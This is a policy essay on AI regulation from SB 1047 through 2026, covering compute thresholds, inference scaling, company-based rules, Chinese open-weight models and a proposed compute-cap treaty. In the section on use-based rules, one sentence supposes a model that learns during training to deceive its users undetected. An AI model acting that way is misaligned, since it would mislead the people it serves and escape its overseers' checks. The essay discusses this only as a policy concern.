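Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In June the supporters also included a service workers' union, AI safety researchers and some small AI companies. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and other trade groups that represent large technology companies. OpenAI also opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). a16z told Wiener that he faced pushback from "nearly every major developer and investor". But Elon Musk, who owns xAI, backed the bill.

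The bill was supported by what Andreessen called Baptists, who sincerely believe in regulation, but opposed by most of what he called bootleggers, who stand to profit from it. The large AI companies are unlikely to have arranged a bill they were lobbying against, and a16z weakened its own case by reporting how many of them disliked it.

A rule can still help big companies that don't want it if it hurts their rivals more. Wiener often pointed out that the large laboratories had already promised the White House they would do this kind of safety testing. The bill would have added fairly little work for them, while a new competitor would have had to set up the testing from scratch. But that competitor would also have been spending over $100 million on computing for one model, so the disadvantage would probably have been small.

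### Dangerous models below the line

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave nearly the opposite reason to a16z's. He worried mainly that the bill's threshold would miss dangerous models, rather than that it would catch too many developers. He argued that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Much like Ng, he also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He still said that California needed safety protocols and should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

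Sara Hooker had made the technical case for this in July, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She points out that small new models often beat much larger old ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. The next year, the smallest Llama 3 model outperformed it with a fifth of the compute. Hooker also stresses that many techniques, such as letting a model use tools or reason step by step, make it much better without adding to its training compute, so a threshold doesn't account for them.

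Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker judges thresholds by the wrong standard, since thresholds are meant only as a first filter. This doesn't settle Newsom's worry, because a dangerous model below the threshold would skip testing and no second step would catch the mistake. The best defence of the filter is that new abilities tend to appear first in the most expensive models, so testing those can give regulators a year or two of warning before cheaper models catch up.

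OpenAI made that defence harder in September 2024, about two weeks before the veto, when it released o1-preview and o1-mini. It had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores on a hard mathematics competition for school students rose with the time they spent reasoning. Longer reasoning uses more inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so writing a hundred times as much reasoning takes about a hundred times the inference compute.

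Ball's *An Extraordinary Alien* (2024) argued within days that regulators could no longer judge what a model could do by its training compute, because the same model became more capable when it had longer to think. He was especially struck that o1-mini, which he suspected was almost small enough to run on a home computer, beat GPT-4o and the largest Llama on the mathematics competition. OpenAI hadn't published o1-mini's training compute, so Ball could only guess that it fell below the American, European and Californian regulatory thresholds, but his argument doesn't depend on that one model.

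Pistillo and Villalobos later estimated that a developer could reduce training compute by a factor of about 100 by using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is normally efficient. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then match one trained with 10^26 while staying below both SB 1047's threshold and the European one. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, they alone would take about five years to achieve the same reduction. For mathematics and programming, training compute could fall by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but this would take 100,000 to a million times more inference compute. These are rough estimates from experiments that researchers had designed for other purposes.

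Using more computation per answer instead of training a bigger model is expensive for anyone with many users. If an ordinary answer costs a cent, an answer that takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation costs $1 to $10. A company giving a million answers a day would then pay $1 million to $10 million a day instead of $10,000, so it would often be cheaper to train a bigger model and accept the regulation. But somebody who wants help with a weapon may need only a few hundred good answers and can easily afford them. The threshold is therefore easiest to get around for the kind of misuse that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

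Large models also improve when they reason for longer, and Ball expected OpenAI and its rivals to apply the method to them soon. A compute threshold can therefore still identify most frontier models, but falling below it doesn't mean a model is harmless.

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for inference compute when they calculate thresholds. But a developer can't know in advance how long other people will let a model think, especially if the model is open. Ball thought that policing inference would mean watching everything people do with language models, which would invade their privacy and push some of them towards systems that no government could see. He preferred to regulate people's conduct with AI, though he later favoured rules for the largest AI companies.

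Regulators could avoid the surveillance by having developers give models plenty of time to reason in tests before release. They would still need a way to choose which small models to test. The performance clause that Wiener deleted in June might have provided one, since it covered any model that performed as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, whatever its own training compute. Deleting the clause protected small developers from the gradual expansion of coverage that a16z feared, but it removed the bill's main means of catching small models that had become dangerous.

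## 2025 and 2026: Company-based rules, China and open-weight models

### Regulating the company

In July 2025, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed replacing compute thresholds with entity-based regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should mainly cover the large companies that develop it, whatever the size of any one model. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House.

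Ball and Ramakrishnan repeat Ball's point about o1, that training compute is a poor guide to a model's abilities because longer reasoning can improve them too. They add that training compute is also hard to count. The stages after pre-training once used so little compute that it hardly mattered whether a law counted them. By mid-2025 observers put these stages, which include reinforcement learning, at 10% to 20% of a model's training compute and expected the share to grow. Developers were also using models to write training text for other models, which itself takes compute. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, and it isn't obvious whether the repeated work should count twice. If models someday keep learning while people use them, every answer they give might count as training.

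Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 for generating artificial training text. The total is 8, 9.5 or 11.5 × 10^25, depending on which of these the law counts, and only the last figure exceeds the 10^26 threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could settle such questions. But different states might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their compute accounting to stay under the threshold. Regulators might then have to audit training runs without making anyone safer.

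Some risks also have little to do with any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might run hundreds of small models together, or use a model to trade on financial markets without releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which American law regulates largely as companies because their products change quickly and their safety depends on day-to-day management. Drugs rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory, so the law regulates them one at a time.

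Ng and LeCun wanted to regulate applications, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reject that as the main approach too. They think it can be more burdensome than regulating models, because far more people use AI than develop it. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected access to things like jobs, loans and insurance. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Use-based rules also come too late for some dangers. If a model learns to deceive people during training, its users usually won't be able to detect this and may be the ones it deceives.

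Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. They don't settle what those companies should have to do. The possibilities range from publishing safety information, which they think is justified in some form, to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. They are arguing for a better way to decide which companies the rules cover. It would be a mistake to cite the paper as a case against frontier rules altogether, since some of the options they describe are much stricter than SB 1047.

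A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous abilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer to that.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, combines both kinds of trigger. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish some information when it releases the model and report serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested a similar combination as an intermediate step, but with spending in place of revenue. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has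 nothing to sell yet could exceed their spending threshold and still avoid California's heavier duties.

Laws still differ on which computation to count. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention the computation used to produce synthetic training data, which the European rules include.

New York's RAISE Act is another state law on frontier models. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ball cited the similar transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as a sign that states could be useful laboratories for policy. a16z was much more critical. When New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Midha wrote on X that it would only hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead.

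### The China argument

Andreessen's 2023 essay contains the fullest version of Midha's complaint. He called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. He argued that limits at home would slow only the companies that obeyed them, and that China's companies would not obey them. He also believed that the leading country's values would spread with its technology. In his view, the Chinese government saw AI as a way to control its population and meant to export it, so he wanted American companies to move as fast as they could.

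The best early evidence for his view came on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put its training compute at about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is about a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, less than half the European threshold and a twenty-fifth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

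R1 therefore showed that a very good model could fall below both thresholds. There had been hardly any American limits, so R1 did not show that they had helped China. The executive order had only required reports, and Trump revoked it on the day R1 came out. DeepSeek had caught up with companies that were free to train models as large as they could afford. China faced the tighter restriction, because American export controls kept the most advanced chips from its laboratories.

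Chinese models have since stayed close to the frontier. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the parameters later that month. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* called it clearly the strongest open model yet and estimated that open models were now perhaps three to five months behind closed ones, down from six to nine. thezvi was less impressed in *On Kimi K3* and guessed that the gap was six months, and at least four. According to Building Our Future's *Build an American Third-Path for AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two earlier Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average lag at about four months in September, when the four best models were closed and the next four were open.

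Sources disagree about how Moonshot did it. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the company had used distillation on an industrial scale, training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). According to Interconnects, distillation could explain only a small part of K3's performance, and better engineering deserves more credit. Moonshot says that K3's new design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor. If Kratsios is right about the servers, though, K3 is partly evidence that Chinese companies can get around limits on chips, and weaker evidence that they can do without the restricted chips.

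With Chinese companies a few months behind, American companies would soon lose their lead under a cap that bound only them. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a cap, estimate that the United States could pause alone for only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The argument is much weaker against a threshold that triggers tests and reports, because these would barely slow a company that can afford a training run large enough to cross it.

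Chinese models have spread mainly because anyone can download them. According to Interconnects, Chinese laboratories had to publish their models to get attention and users. Ball adds that they lacked the chips to serve many customers themselves, which would make their openness partly an unintended result of American export controls. Users can also retrain downloaded models, so the models need not keep their makers' values.

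### The fight over open weights

K3 revived an argument within the American government over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. LeCun had been expecting a dispute like this. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate much of a spying campaign, and a US senator called for urgent regulation. LeCun told him on X that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him and using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Claude is a closed model, so the campaign was poor evidence for restricting open ones in particular. But Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts, which a developer can't do when hackers run a downloaded model themselves.

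On 24 July 2026, the industry answered the proposed restrictions with an open letter. The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including a16z, Meta, Microsoft and Y Combinator, but not OpenAI. Reports differ because the list then grew. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) noted on 28 July that OpenAI was on Microsoft's longer version, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August. The August list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Anthropic said in its own statement that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

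The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall a model after its release. It argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws a single company would miss. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more compute, but doesn't discuss compute thresholds.

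a16z's signature sits awkwardly with Andreessen's essay. In 2023 he had warned that China would spread its AI around the world, and three years later his firm was opposing restrictions whose most likely target was Chinese models. The two positions fit together if the answer to Chinese open models is better American ones, which is roughly what the letter recommends. But in July 2026 the best open models were Chinese.

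Ball had meanwhile joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures. In the June interview he called himself a "spiritual supporter of open source" but described the economics and the national security problems as pretty rough. A day after K3's release he went further, in a post that the X user onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. He wrote that open-weight models were "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in AI. If they came to dominate, he wrote, one probable outcome was "full AI communism", a "dystopian hellscape" in which the state would provide AI as public infrastructure.

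Suppose a company spends $3 billion to develop a model that earns it $500 million a month until somebody gives away an equally good one. The company makes a profit of $3 billion if that takes a year, but loses $1 billion if it takes four months, and a loss would make investors less eager to pay for the next model. Interconnects agreed that open models would slow the leading laboratories in this way and welcomed it, because society would have more time to adapt and more organisations would have a say. Stout disagreed with Ball. Linux is free, but companies built Android and much of cloud computing on it, so free models might also move profits to other parts of the industry. And if customers still pay for the best models, free ones that trail by a few months do less damage.

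If Ball is right, open-weight releases partly serve the purpose of a compute cap, because they reduce the money available for bigger training runs. Self-described accelerationists would then have to choose between faster progress at the frontier and wider access to existing models.

Many readers took the post as advocacy for his employer. Ball had also predicted that the Trump administration would use vague official warnings to scare regulated companies away from Chinese models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, read this as an admission of regulatory capture. Ball later said he wasn't recommending what he had predicted. In the same post, he had written that he might be comfortable with open models as risky as K3. OpenAI signed the industry letter within days. By September, Mozilla reported, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

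### The objections against a real cap

Most of the rules in this dispute were thresholds rather than caps, so the objections to them have to be tested separately against a cap. The most detailed proposal for a cap is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. It would forbid new training runs above 10^24 operations. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times that amount in 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI applications. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt could last for decades.

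Andreessen, LeCun and Ng made their best-known arguments before this treaty existed, so any application of them to it is an inference. Ball and Ramakrishnan came closer to addressing something like it. They wrote that if dangerous abilities spread widely, governments might consider strict limits on who may use or possess powerful models, but that these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without intensive international coordination. Ball has also shown some interest in voluntary slowdowns. In the June interview, he discussed a Federal Trade Commission letter that would let companies coordinate on a narrow slowdown without facing a cartel case.

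A treaty that binds both China and the United States would avoid the one-sided restraint Andreessen complains about, provided each country can check that the other is complying. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies locate the world's AI chips, and would ban clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors with access to those facilities would check how the chips were being used. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would take two years to do 10^24 operations.

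A government that wanted to cheat would hide more than 16 chips. At 40% of full speed, about 320 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months. They would cost about $10 million at the treaty's 2025 prices, and the agencies might well miss them. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 32,000 chips and $1 billion, and would be much harder to conceal. This supports a low cap, because a cluster small enough to hide could not get far above it. The allegations about Moonshot's servers in Thailand suggest that governments do not yet track chips this well, although export controls lack the inspections and Chinese cooperation that the treaty assumes.

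The start-up objection was mostly wrong about SB 1047, but it does apply to this proposal. A small company would need approval even to train a model with about as much compute as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Ng's complaint that compute is a bad measure of danger is also much stronger here, because the treaty would forbid harmless models along with dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable and say that many experts put the risk at around that level. Ng's illustrative estimate was 1 in 10 million, a million times lower, and the treaty would make no sense if the risk were that small.

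The capture argument also changes under the treaty. Large companies could tolerate SB 1047's tests, but the treaty would stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from training the models their investors are counting on, so they would have little financial reason to seek it. Once it was in force, however, they could keep selling existing models that no newcomer was allowed to match, though open-weight models already released would limit that advantage.

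LeCun's objection to restricting research applies fully here, because the cap can't work unless research is restricted too. *Taking control* (2023) had proposed the same figure of 10^24 two years earlier. If algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, a run of that size could, by the time of the treaty, do what would have taken six or seven times as much compute in 2023. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that makes frontier training more efficient, and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. They admit that the political will for this does not exist. It may have grown a little since. In July 2026, Willison reports, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately.

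Longer reasoning could also weaken the cap, since it improves a model without adding to its training compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined this in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* during a fellowship at the institute, though the conclusions are his own. He compared public test results for models with different amounts of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, models trained with about 10^24 operations had to write 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is 14 times as many, although he summarises the trade-off as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times.

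The gains also stopped beyond a certain length of reasoning, and models with more training compute did better at every length. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that this slightly weakens the worry that a model at the cap could match one trained with a thousand times more compute by reasoning for longer. He still thinks that anyone setting a threshold should allow for the abilities that longer reasoning can add. His data are limited, most of the training figures for closed models are estimates, and he did not test having a model try a problem many times and keeping the best answer.

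He is more worried about developers training on the results. A model could reason at length, and its best answers could be used to train a better model of the same size, which could then repeat the process. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, so such data is getting cheaper to produce. He can't tell from public data whether any laboratory has made this process work. The treaty would forbid post-training runs above 10^23 operations, which limits how much of this data a developer could use. But most of the computation would go into generating the answers, which could look to an inspector much like ordinary use of a permitted model.
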